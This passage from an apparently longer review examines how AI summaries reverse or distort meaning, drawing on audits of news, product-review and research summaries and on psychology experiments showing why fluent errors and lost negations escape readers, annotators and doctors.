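These are excellent results for the two kinds of error closest to polarity inversion, and they seem to conflict with the judges' mediocre scores in DIAL-SUMMER. The measures differ, since the table ignores false alarms. The errors also differ, because a model asked to insert an error produces a clear contradiction of a passage it can quote. Natural errors tend to arise where the conversation is confusing, and the same confusion can mislead the judge. Judges would therefore probably detect fewer than 97.9% of the speaker swaps that assistants make on their own.

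False alarms could also inflate the failure rates, particularly for the best model. In the test with 90 answers, failures were common, so a few false alarms made little difference. In the search, about 95% of GPT-5.2-chat's answers passed. If MARC wrongly failed 2% of the acceptable answers, false alarms would make up more than a third of that model's reported failures. Khairy and colleagues do not describe any human check of the failures.

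The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, the 177 questions that GPT-5.2-chat had failed, and it answered 46% of them acceptably. They describe these as subtle questions that no model handles, but if that were true, the weaker model should have failed nearly all of them. A substantial number of the 177 failures may be false alarms, and others may be chance slips that GPT-5.2-chat wouldn't repeat if asked again.

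## News, product reviews and research papers: audits of AI summaries

People reading a news summary usually can't spot its errors from memory, as someone who attended a meeting might when reading a summary of it, but they can often easily open the original article.

### A suspect who became the victim

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices, included a feature that condensed several notifications from the same app into a line or two. In December 2024, BBC News reported that a summary of its notifications falsely claimed Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Prosecutors had charged Mangione with murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The BBC complained to Apple, which suspended the summaries for news apps the following month.

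This error at least partly swaps the roles. The summary keeps Mangione as the shooter but puts him in Thompson's place as the victim. It read like an ordinary headline and appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had every reason to take it for the BBC's own reporting. Audits try to measure how common such errors are, which a single incident can't show.

### Grading 41,331 browser summaries

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features built into three web browsers: Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity Comet. Their software opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets in each browser in February and March 2026 and requested the default summary, as an ordinary user would. GPT-5.5 then graded the 41,331 summaries in two steps:

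1. It split each summary into sentences that make sense on their own, replacing words like "he" and "this" with what they refer to.
2. It compared each sentence with the article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A sentence counted as supported only if the article supported every fact in it. If one fact was contradicted and another unverifiable, the label was "contradicted".

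On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and left 14.7% unverifiable. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported and 1.8% contradicted, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6% and 3.3%. The outlet's political leaning made almost no difference.

A polarity inversion contradicts its source, so a perfect grader would label every inversion "contradicted", along with wrong dates, names and numbers. The 2.5% of sentences with that label would then be an upper limit on inversions. But an imperfect grader may label some inversions "supported" or "unverifiable", the labels given to the other 97.5% of sentences. If even 1% of those sentences were inversions, the upper limit would rise to about 3.5%.

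Xia and colleagues checked GPT-5.5 against human labels on 880 sentences from 90 summaries, and the two agreed on 94%. This leaves about 53 disagreements, while the human labels included only 19 contradictions, so GPT-5.5 could still miss many of them. The paper reports no separate agreement figure for contradictions. The human labels put 2.2% of the sample in the "contradicted" group, which is reassuringly close to GPT-5.5's 2.5% for the full set, though the two may not have flagged the same sentences. The task is also hard for people. On 269 sentences that two annotators labelled independently, they agreed on 87%.

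Of the 19 contradictions in the sample, 11 were attribution errors, six were inaccurate wording, and one was a made-up claim. In the remaining case, the summary gave the correct title of a book by Anthony Fauci and the article had it wrong. One sentence came closest to a polarity inversion. It stated that Donald Trump had not tried to reconcile with Nikki Haley, his rival for the Republican nomination, when the article said he had made few attempts.

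Attribution errors are the main reason to doubt the upper limit, because another 40 of them were among the 144 unverifiable sentences. They often arise when a summary merges two speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" become "A and B said X and Y". If B had denied X, the merged sentence reverses B's position. A grader who doesn't connect it with B's denial may label it unverifiable, because the article never has B saying X. Adding the 40 to the 19 gives a more cautious upper limit of 59 in 880, or 6.7%. The real rate of inversions is probably far lower, since most misattributions don't reverse anyone's position. For example, one summary said that both rights advocates and local officials had predicted that 200 immigration agents would carry out raids in Chicago, when only one advocate had given that number.

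The rates apply only to pages the browser could read. Chrome sometimes wrote a plausible summary of an article hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors. The researchers discarded 628 Chrome summaries for this reason.

They also found that changes of tone were much more common than contradictions. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% received a calmer summary, and about a third of those that favored or criticized a party received a neutral one. In one case, Comet's summary said that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something was misleading, while Edge's said that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible and argued that the criticism oversimplified key facts. Edge's wording is milder but attributes the same position to the author, so it isn't an inversion.

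### Why the broadcasters found more faults

Two earlier audits by public broadcasters found much worse results for AI and the news. In the first, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news, and prompted them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers and found significant issues in 51% (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or didn't appear in the article (Advanced Television, 2025, *Study*).

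The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized a second, larger round with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants. In October, the EBU (2025) announced that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. On questions comparable to those in the first round, the BBC's own figure for significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, ASIS International reports.

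Xia and colleagues conclude that news summaries are more accurate than these audits suggested. But the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Browser audit | Second broadcasters' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize the article on the screen | Answer a question about the news |
| Material | US political articles in English | News questions in 14 languages |
| Unit counted | Sentence | Whole answer |
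| Grader | GPT-5.5 | Journalists at the broadcasters |
| Possible faults | Anything the article doesn't support | Also poor sourcing, missing context, and opinion presented as fact |

Much of the gap comes from counting errors by sentence rather than by whole summary or answer. Summaries in the hand-checked sample had about ten sentences each, so a summary can have 90% of its sentences right and still contain an error. The article supported every sentence in only 42.1% of Comet's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's. On average, about 73% of browser summaries had at least one sentence that failed the check. The closest figure for the assistants, also reported by ASIS International, is that 81% of answers had a problem of any size, so the two kinds of product look much more alike when counted this way.

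Rates of more serious errors also look similar at first. The 19 contradicted sentences came from 90 summaries, so up to 21% of those summaries contained one, and journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. However, many of the contradictions were trivial, such as a plural in place of a singular, while the 20% includes only major problems. The browsers were therefore probably more accurate than the assistants, but by less than the figures of 82.8% and 45% suggest.

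The difference in task probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. An assistant has to find its own sources, and it may pick an old article or credit a claim to the wrong outlet, whereas a browser summarizing an open page has only one source. Some of the assistants' errors would not count as unfaithful summaries. For example, an answer that accurately repeats an outdated article doesn't reverse what the article said.

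The broadcasters had some reason to grade strictly, since they were judging how other companies' products treat their own work and, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, were pressing regulators to act. The browser audit has no such conflict, but it depends on the judgment of a language model, GPT-5.5. Neither study counted reversals separately. If a summary credited a politician's view to an opponent, the broadcasters could have counted it as an accuracy problem, and GPT-5.5 could have labeled it contradicted or unverifiable.

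### Product reviews that changed their tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of summaries, averaged across six models and two kinds of text. The models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change whenever the two labels differed. The rate ranged from 14.5%, for Llama 3 8B on reviews, to 45.9%, for Qwen3-4B on interviews.

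A shift from neutral to negative counts as much as one from positive to negative. The two are separate in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, which covers four of the models. "Reversal" here means a change from positive to negative or the other way round:

| Model | Interviews: any change | Interviews: reversal | Reviews: any change | Reviews: reversal |
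|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 0.1% | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 0.2% | 14.9% | 2.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 26.2% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.0% |

Only about one change in fifteen was a full reversal of sentiment. Even a full reversal isn't the same as a polarity inversion, because a summary can turn a mixed review negative by leaving out the praise, without contradicting anything in the review. A summary could also state that headphones hurt the ears when the reviewer said they don't, and still be positive overall.

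Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched the customers' star ratings, grouped into the same three classes, 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if no summary had altered anything. Three of the four models scored between 14.5% and 16% on reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because a summary repeats much of the review, so the share of false changes should be lower. But one of the paper's examples looks like a false change. A customer praises some features of a tablet, then complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o mini labelled this review neutral and its summary negative, although the summary mentions both the praise and the return.

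The researchers also tested whether such changes affect what people buy. They recruited 70 people and chose examples in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The abstract states that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading the summary. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which makes summary readers about 62% more likely to buy (84/52 ≈ 1.62). Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

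This is good evidence that a summary with the wrong sentiment can change a decision, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI summaries in general, because the researchers picked extreme cases. They also didn't include summaries that kept the original sentiment, so part of the effect could come from reading something shorter and tidier than a customer's review.

The statistical certainty is probably overstated too. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78. In a comparison of this kind, that statistic can't exceed the number of answers, so the 70 people must have given several answers each. The standard test treats every answer as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The gap is 32 points, so a better analysis is unlikely to eliminate the effect, though its size is less certain than the reported statistic indicates.

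### Research findings that grew broader

In summaries of research, the best-documented error is a change of scope. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader:

- It drops the limits on who the result applies to, so a finding about the patients in a trial becomes one about patients in general.
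- It changes the past tense to the present, so "lowered" becomes "lowers".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The researchers tested the newest models in March 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

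In summaries of 100 medical articles, three systems also drew broad conclusions more often than the experts who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The abstract describes the systems' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain such conclusions, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, that ratio would imply about 76% for the systems' summaries, less than twice as many.

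Most models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies, and the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Alessa and colleagues had little more success with a prompt that warned against altering sentiment. With Llama 3 8B, the rate of sentiment changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews.

None of these broader conclusions has to be a polarity inversion. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That is broader than the original, but the "not" is still there. The coding scheme would also miss a real reversal if the summary kept the past tense and the limits of the study. With an invented finding, "The drug did not lower deaths among the trial's patients",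 the two kinds of error separate like this:

| Summary | Scope | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| The drug does not lower deaths. | Broader | Kept |
| The drug lowered deaths among the trial's patients. | Kept | Reversed |
| The drug lowers deaths. | Broader | Reversed |

Peters and Chin-Yee would count the first and third summaries as overgeneralizations and the second as faithful in scope, although the first is much closer to the truth than the second.

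Leaving out a qualifier can invert a finding for some readers. If a trial finds that a drug helps people under 65 but does nothing for older patients, the summary "The drug is effective" is wrong for a 70-year-old.

There seems to be no published count of how often models summarize a null or negative result as a positive one. Examples from Peters and Chin-Yee show two ways this could happen, the first of which is omission. In a trial in young people, the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control, which leaves out the null result. If a model were then given only that claim and asked whether the drug had helped with weight, its answer would be a guess.

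The second is rewording a comparison. An abstract reported that patients taking aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than patients taking enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. Llama 3.3 70B correctly wrote that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots. To do this, it had to reverse the order of the drugs and replace a bad outcome (more clots) with a good one (better prevention). If it had made only the second change, it would have wrongly written that aspirin is more effective.

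AI summaries may be especially likely to reverse null results. In the tests with short questions, models ignored a "not" most often when they were confident of the answer without it. If most abstracts in a model's training data report that a treatment worked, the model may be biased toward reporting the same for a new abstract. To test this, researchers could give models matched abstracts that differ only in whether the treatment worked, and count how often the summaries reverse the finding.

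## Why readers pass over a fluent reversal: laboratory experiments

Suppose a patient tells her surgeon that she didn't stop taking her blood thinner before an operation, and the summary reads, "Patient stopped blood thinner before surgery." The argument that fluency hides such a mistake has four steps:

1. The sentence is grammatical and natural, so nothing on its surface makes the reader stop.
2. Every word in it belongs to the topic, so it roughly matches what the reader already knows.
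3. It is easy to read, and people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth.
4. Negation takes effort to process, so readers may miss or misread a "not".

Researchers have tested the first step on AI-written summaries, though not on reversed ones. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers guessed whether research abstracts were written by a person, written by a language model, or written by a person and edited by a model. They did no better than chance. Of 33 guesses about abstracts written entirely by a model, 3 were right and 20 credited a person alone. One reader thought such an abstract was "written by a well educated researcher". If people can't recognize a model's prose by its style, they probably can't use style to recognize its reversals either.

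The experiments on the other three steps used trivia questions, statements about cities and simple pictures, so applying their results to AI summaries is an inference. The experiment with altered product reviews is closer to ordinary use. Readers were more willing to buy after reading a summary that was too positive, but the experiment didn't test why they believed what they read.

### The Moses illusion

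Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even if they know the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Speckmann and Unkelbach warned participants that some questions might be faulty, yet those who knew the facts still gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time. When participants judged statements true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. Summaries consist of statements, so 26.5% is probably the better guide, though these participants were looking for errors and most readers of a summary are not.

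Readers overlook a wrong word only if it fits the context. The illusion disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses". The usual explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence only roughly with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. If so, a missing "not" should be very hard to notice, because every remaining word is right.

Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of these experiments. Those closest to a polarity inversion are by Barton and Sanford (1993), who asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. Only 26–46% noticed that survivors are alive when the crash involved a plane, depending on the wording, compared with 73–93% when it involved a bicycle. People expect to hear about survivors after a plane crash, so they may give the word little thought. In another version, they asked where to bury "the surviving dead", and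 only 23% of people noticed the contradiction.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 participants. In the first, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and "can't say" was always an option. They still chose the mistaken answer to 49% of the faulty questions. Later participants could win or lose money, but this reduced the illusion only slightly. Some of the mistakes may reflect ignorance, though, since a separate group of students correctly answered only 69.7% of direct questions about the same facts.

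Directing attention to the incorrect word helps more. In a French experiment in Büttner's table, people missed the error in 34.1% of false statements when the sentence emphasized some other word, but only 9.2% when it emphasized the incorrect one, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark." In a Dutch experiment, people missed 18.3% of errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they balanced accuracy and speed. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite evidence that experts are less susceptible. A doctor who carefully reads a note about her own patient may therefore do better than students answering trivia questions. But a summary doesn't emphasize the incorrect word, so she can't know in advance which one to check.

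### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Wording, typeface, color and familiarity all affect it. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colors that stood out more or less clearly from a white background. Students judged the less visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Text color has no bearing on whether such statements are true, so ease of reading itself seems to have made them more convincing.

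The effect of visibility on how true a statement seems is small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If two groups of readers differed by that much, their scores would overlap by about 95%. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, averaging 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. The effect of visibility may also depend on contrast with earlier statements. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several difficult ones. An AI summary is usually smooth throughout, so it would offer few such contrasts.

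Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether ease of reading affects the Moses illusion. Students saw two questions, either in black Arial or in a grey script font that was harder to read. One was a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The other named the wrong biblical figure. The first experiment used the Moses question, and the second asked what swallowed Joshua, instead of Jonah. Students were told to write "can't say" if a question had no correct answer.

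| Answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken answer about Moses | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Mistaken answer about Joshua | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| "Switzerland", first experiment | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| "Switzerland", second experiment | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

An exact test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.05 for Moses and 0.10 for Joshua, so neither result is strong alone, but both effects are in the same direction. The hard-to-read font also reduced correct answers to the sound question, clearly in the first experiment and less so in the second. It apparently made students doubt the first answer that came to mind, right or wrong. An AI summary in a hard-to-read font might therefore lead readers to question more reversals, but also more true statements.

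Visible mistakes may not put readers on guard. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, report three studies in which some faulty questions of the Moses kind also contained a typo or a missing word. These surface errors distracted people from the error of meaning, and there was no clear sign that noticing them made people read more deeply. This weakens the first step of the argument, because if typos don't help readers find a reversal, readers lose no useful warning when a summary has none.

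### The cost of a "not"

In a standard test of negation, people read a sentence such as "The star isn't above the cross", look at a picture of the two symbols, and decide whether the sentence is true. Such studies commonly find that people are faster to confirm a positive sentence than to reject it, but faster to reject a negative sentence than to confirm it (Breheny, 2020, *Verifying negative sentences*, citing Clark and Chase, 1972, among others).

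One explanation is that readers of "The star isn't above the cross" first imagine the star above the cross and then reverse the result. If the picture shows the star on top, it matches what they imagined, and they quickly judge the sentence false. If the cross is on top, the sentence is true, but readers take longer to judge it because the picture doesn't match what they imagined. Other research suggests that people read negations this way only in some contexts.

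Brain recordings also suggest that a negation takes time to have its full effect. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, a picture appeared either 250 or 1,500 milliseconds after the sentence. With the short delay, the brain's early response to the picture depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object, but not on whether it had said the object was absent. With the long delay, it depended on both. Someone skimming a summary might move on before a "not" has fully registered, although the experiment didn't involve skimming.

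These experiments concern sentences that contain a "not". The summary about the blood thinner left out the "not", so readers have no negation to process, and the wrong sentence is easier to read than the correct one would have been. Adding a "not" by mistake makes the wrong sentence harder to read. If ease of reading hides errors, readers should miss lost negations more often than added ones. There seems to be no published test of this prediction with summaries.

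Readers can also reverse the meaning of a sentence that is in front of them. Wason and Reich (1979), in *A verbal illusion*, studied the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." It literally means that we can ignore any head injury, however trivial, just as "No crumb is too small to be eaten" means that we can eat any crumb, however small. Most people take it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury. In a later replication, alerting people to the problem helped somewhat, but the misreading remained common.

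Here common sense overrides grammar, which could either correct or conceal an error in a summary. Readers may repair an absurd reversed sentence without noticing and come away with the right idea, but they have no reason to question a reversal that matches what they expected. In the tests with short questions, language models also tended to miss an unexpected "not", so the reversals in AI summaries may often be the ones readers are least likely to catch.

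### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

The closest experiments with machine output use translations. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 adults in the United States five translated news passages and said that one system had produced them all. The first three and the last were good. The fourth was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32, and fluent but wrong for 28. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then saw a human translation of the passage and reported whether their trust had changed.

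The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The fluent but wrong one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Average trust in the wrong translation didn't fall after people saw the human translation either. It was 3.00 before and 3.11 after. Before seeing the human version, people had to choose between two opposite accounts of the passage, and this analysis included only those who chose the one that matched the faulty translation. The error was therefore probably close to a polarity inversion.

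But the survey used only one example of each kind of error, and it didn't check whether people understood the human translation. Half of the people who had understood all the good translations misunderstood the clumsy passage, so trust may have fallen because people couldn't follow it. The groups were also small, and if ratings in the control group varied as much as those in the group with the wrong translation, the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in trust to a drop of about 1.3 points, relative to the control group.

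A larger study supports the link between fluency and belief. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, had 63 professional translators judge machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. Before seeing the original, the translators rated each passage's fluency and how likely its meaning was to match the original. They found 93% of the fluent passages believable, but only 10% of the others. They then saw the original and rated accuracy. About a fifth to a quarter of the inaccurate passages had been believable. With these systems, a reader who distrusted clumsy passages would have avoided most of the inaccurate ones.

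Readers don't always notice clumsiness, though. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors read messages, with English translations, from a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum. They then chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages," which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of the floor.

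Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the English was odd enough that native speakers had spotted the problem in an earlier check. There were only 63 of these visitors, divided among three kinds of error, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The 353 visitors who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meanings. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but the type of error had no significant effect on their confidence.

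After each choice, visitors learned whether they had been right. Those who had seen misleading translations were slightly less willing to use the system again than those who had seen translations with harmless errors of meaning (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). The 2018 survey found no clear loss of trust after a wrong translation, but its participants had no task in which the error had consequences. People who read summaries seldom get feedback this quickly. A manager who reads that a colleague supported a plan may not find out for months that the colleague opposed it.

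Experience seems to help people judge how much they have understood, but experienced readers can still misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested 26 US intelligence analysts who regularly work with machine translations of languages they don't know. The analysts read translated Persian comments and judged whether each was relevant, whom it was about, and whether it was positive or negative. With a single translation, they were least accurate on the last question, at 70.5%. Their accuracy was 72.5% when the translation was adequate and 67.7% when it was potentially misleading, so much of the difficulty remained even with good translations.

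A second translation from a different system made the analysts better at judging relevance but didn't significantly improve their judgments of stance. They were more often right when they felt confident, which is evidence that fluent text doesn't make people uniformly overconfident. However, the translation systems were older than today's language models, and the comments were short and informal, unlike most summaries.

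### Reading without the source

People in the Moses experiments already know the correct fact, as does a doctor who remembers the visit or a manager who attended the meeting. A colleague who wasn't there doesn't know it, so even careful reading can't reveal a plausible reversal. The psychology of fluency therefore matters less for this reader.

We can express the value of fluency as evidence in terms of odds:

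odds of error in a fluent sentence = odds of error in any sentence × P(fluent | wrong) / P(fluent | right)

Suppose an older translation system gets 10 sentences in every 100 wrong, and 30% of its wrong sentences and 90% of its right ones are fluent. Then 84 of the 100 sentences are fluent and 3 of those are wrong, so the chance of an error falls from 10% overall to 3.6% for a fluent sentence. It is sensible to trust this system's fluent sentences more than its clumsy ones. Now suppose a modern summarizer gets one sentence in 100 wrong, and 99% of its sentences are fluent whether they are right or wrong. A fluent sentence is then just as likely to be wrong as any other. Readers are still right to believe most of what the summary says, but its fluency doesn't help them find the errors.

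These numbers are invented, but the gap between style and accuracy is real. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), judges who assessed faithfulness separately from fluency found human summaries more faithful than those by language models. Readers will trust AI summaries more than their style warrants if they carry over habits from clumsier systems, or from human writers whose careful prose often reflects careful work.

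A reader without the source can still check a summary against general knowledge. This catches absurd errors, such as a burial for survivors, but it can mislead when the truth is unusual. Surgeons often tell patients to stop taking blood thinners before an operation. If a patient did not stop, a doctor who knows this will find the false summary "Patient stopped blood thinner before surgery" more plausible than the correct one.

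## How annotators and professionals perform as checkers

Readers who have only the summary depend on checkers who have the source or remember the conversation. In research, these are annotators, whose labels decide which summaries count as faithful. In medicine, they are the clinicians who sign AI drafts. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the safeguard the documents agree on most clearly is the clinician's verification of the note. One document tells clinicians to confirm that the contents are "true, accurate, and complete". Experiments suggest that both annotators and clinicians miss many errors.

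### Labels that follow the average

Researchers usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful. Most test sets have just one human label per summary, though, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether annotators really apply the strict rule. Their example is a summary of three sentences, one of them wrong. If a faithful sentence scores 1 and an unfaithful one 0, there are two ways to combine the scores:

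- minimum: min(1, 1, 0) = 0
- mean: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

The minimum applies the strict rule that a single 0 makes the whole summary unfaithful. The mean gives credit for the two correct sentences. If annotators accept a summary when most of it is right, their labels should follow the mean more closely than the minimum.

The four test sets had no human labels for single sentences, so five open models (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) scored the sentences. Zhang and colleagues then calculated how strongly the existing labels correlated with the minimum and mean of each summary's sentence scores. They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence, and an annotator reread up to 25 of these per test set.

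| Test set | Sentences per summary | Judges for which the mean fits better | "Faithful" summaries with a flag from every judge | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

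The correlations are clear on two test sets and mixed on the other two. On AggreFact-CNN, the correlations for the minimum and the mean never differ by more than 0.02, which is well within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tie can still hide bias, because the minimum should have the higher correlation if every annotator is strict. In their simulation with a perfect judge, the two correlations are equal on DiverSumm when 40% of labels follow a loose rule, under which a summary counts as faithful if at least half of its sentences are.

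HaluEval's 20,000 summaries give the most precise result, but they are weak evidence about annotators. The "faithful" summaries are the highlights from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and ChatGPT wrote the unfaithful ones, so the labels reflect where a summary came from rather than anyone's judgment of it. Leftover website text is also common among the confirmed errors.

Judges' mistakes could also favor the mean. A judge that is wrong about 10% of sentences, roughly the rate for the best of the five, will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 57% of flawless eight-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁸). One false flag drops the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean by only an eighth. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many such mistakes their test can tolerate, checked the judges by hand on 492 sentences, and found all five within the limit.

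The rereading is more direct evidence. Across the four sets, the annotator confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as errors, although seeing only flagged sentences may have encouraged agreement. So people had approved summaries that contained real errors, but this doesn't prove that they were averaging. An annotator who applied the strict rule but overlooked each error half the time would accept 50% of summaries with one error and 12.5% of those with three, so the labels would still depend on the number of errors, much as they would with averaging. A clearer instruction could stop annotators from averaging but wouldn't help them notice the errors they overlook.

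A single reversal in a long, accurate summary is the error most likely to get through. If each faithful sentence scores 1 and a reversed one scores 0, a summary of n sentences with one reversal has a minimum score of 0 but a mean of 1 − 1/n. The clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked averaged 29 sentences, so one reversal in a note of that length leaves a mean of 0.97. The more accurate the other sentences are, the better the note looks as a whole, even if the wrong one records an allergy the patient denied. A test set may then label the note as faithful, and a model trained on such labels could learn to tolerate the same errors.

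Labelling each sentence separately, as Asgari's reviewers did, should reduce the problem but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two test sets with human labels for each sentence, splitting the sentences into smaller claims. The mean again fitted better for every judge, and people had passed some sentences that contained an unsupported claim. "No fever, but has a cough" could pass in the same way when the patient had denied both.

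### Doctors and planted errors

Unlike an annotator, who doesn't bear the consequences of a wrong label, a doctor who approves an AI draft is responsible for what it says. In a 2025 simulation, Biro, who led the test of two commercial scribes, and other researchers examined how well doctors check such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the study. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

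On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts went out entirely unedited. Since at least 65% of physicians missed each error and at most 45% left the draft untouched, at least a fifth must have changed something in a flawed draft without fixing what was wrong. The share of drafts that doctors edit is therefore a poor measure of how well they check.

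This was a small study in one hospital system, and some physicians may have read less carefully than usual because nobody's health depended on the replies. On the other hand, the test was easy in that more than one draft in five was flawed. It is unclear from the summaries of the study whether any of the four errors was a reversal.

If doctors miss most errors, counts that depend on doctors noticing them are too low. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the notes they rated. If they noticed only a third of such errors, the real rate would be about 16%. They were rating notes for a survey, so they probably read more closely than usual, but 5.3% is still better understood as a minimum.

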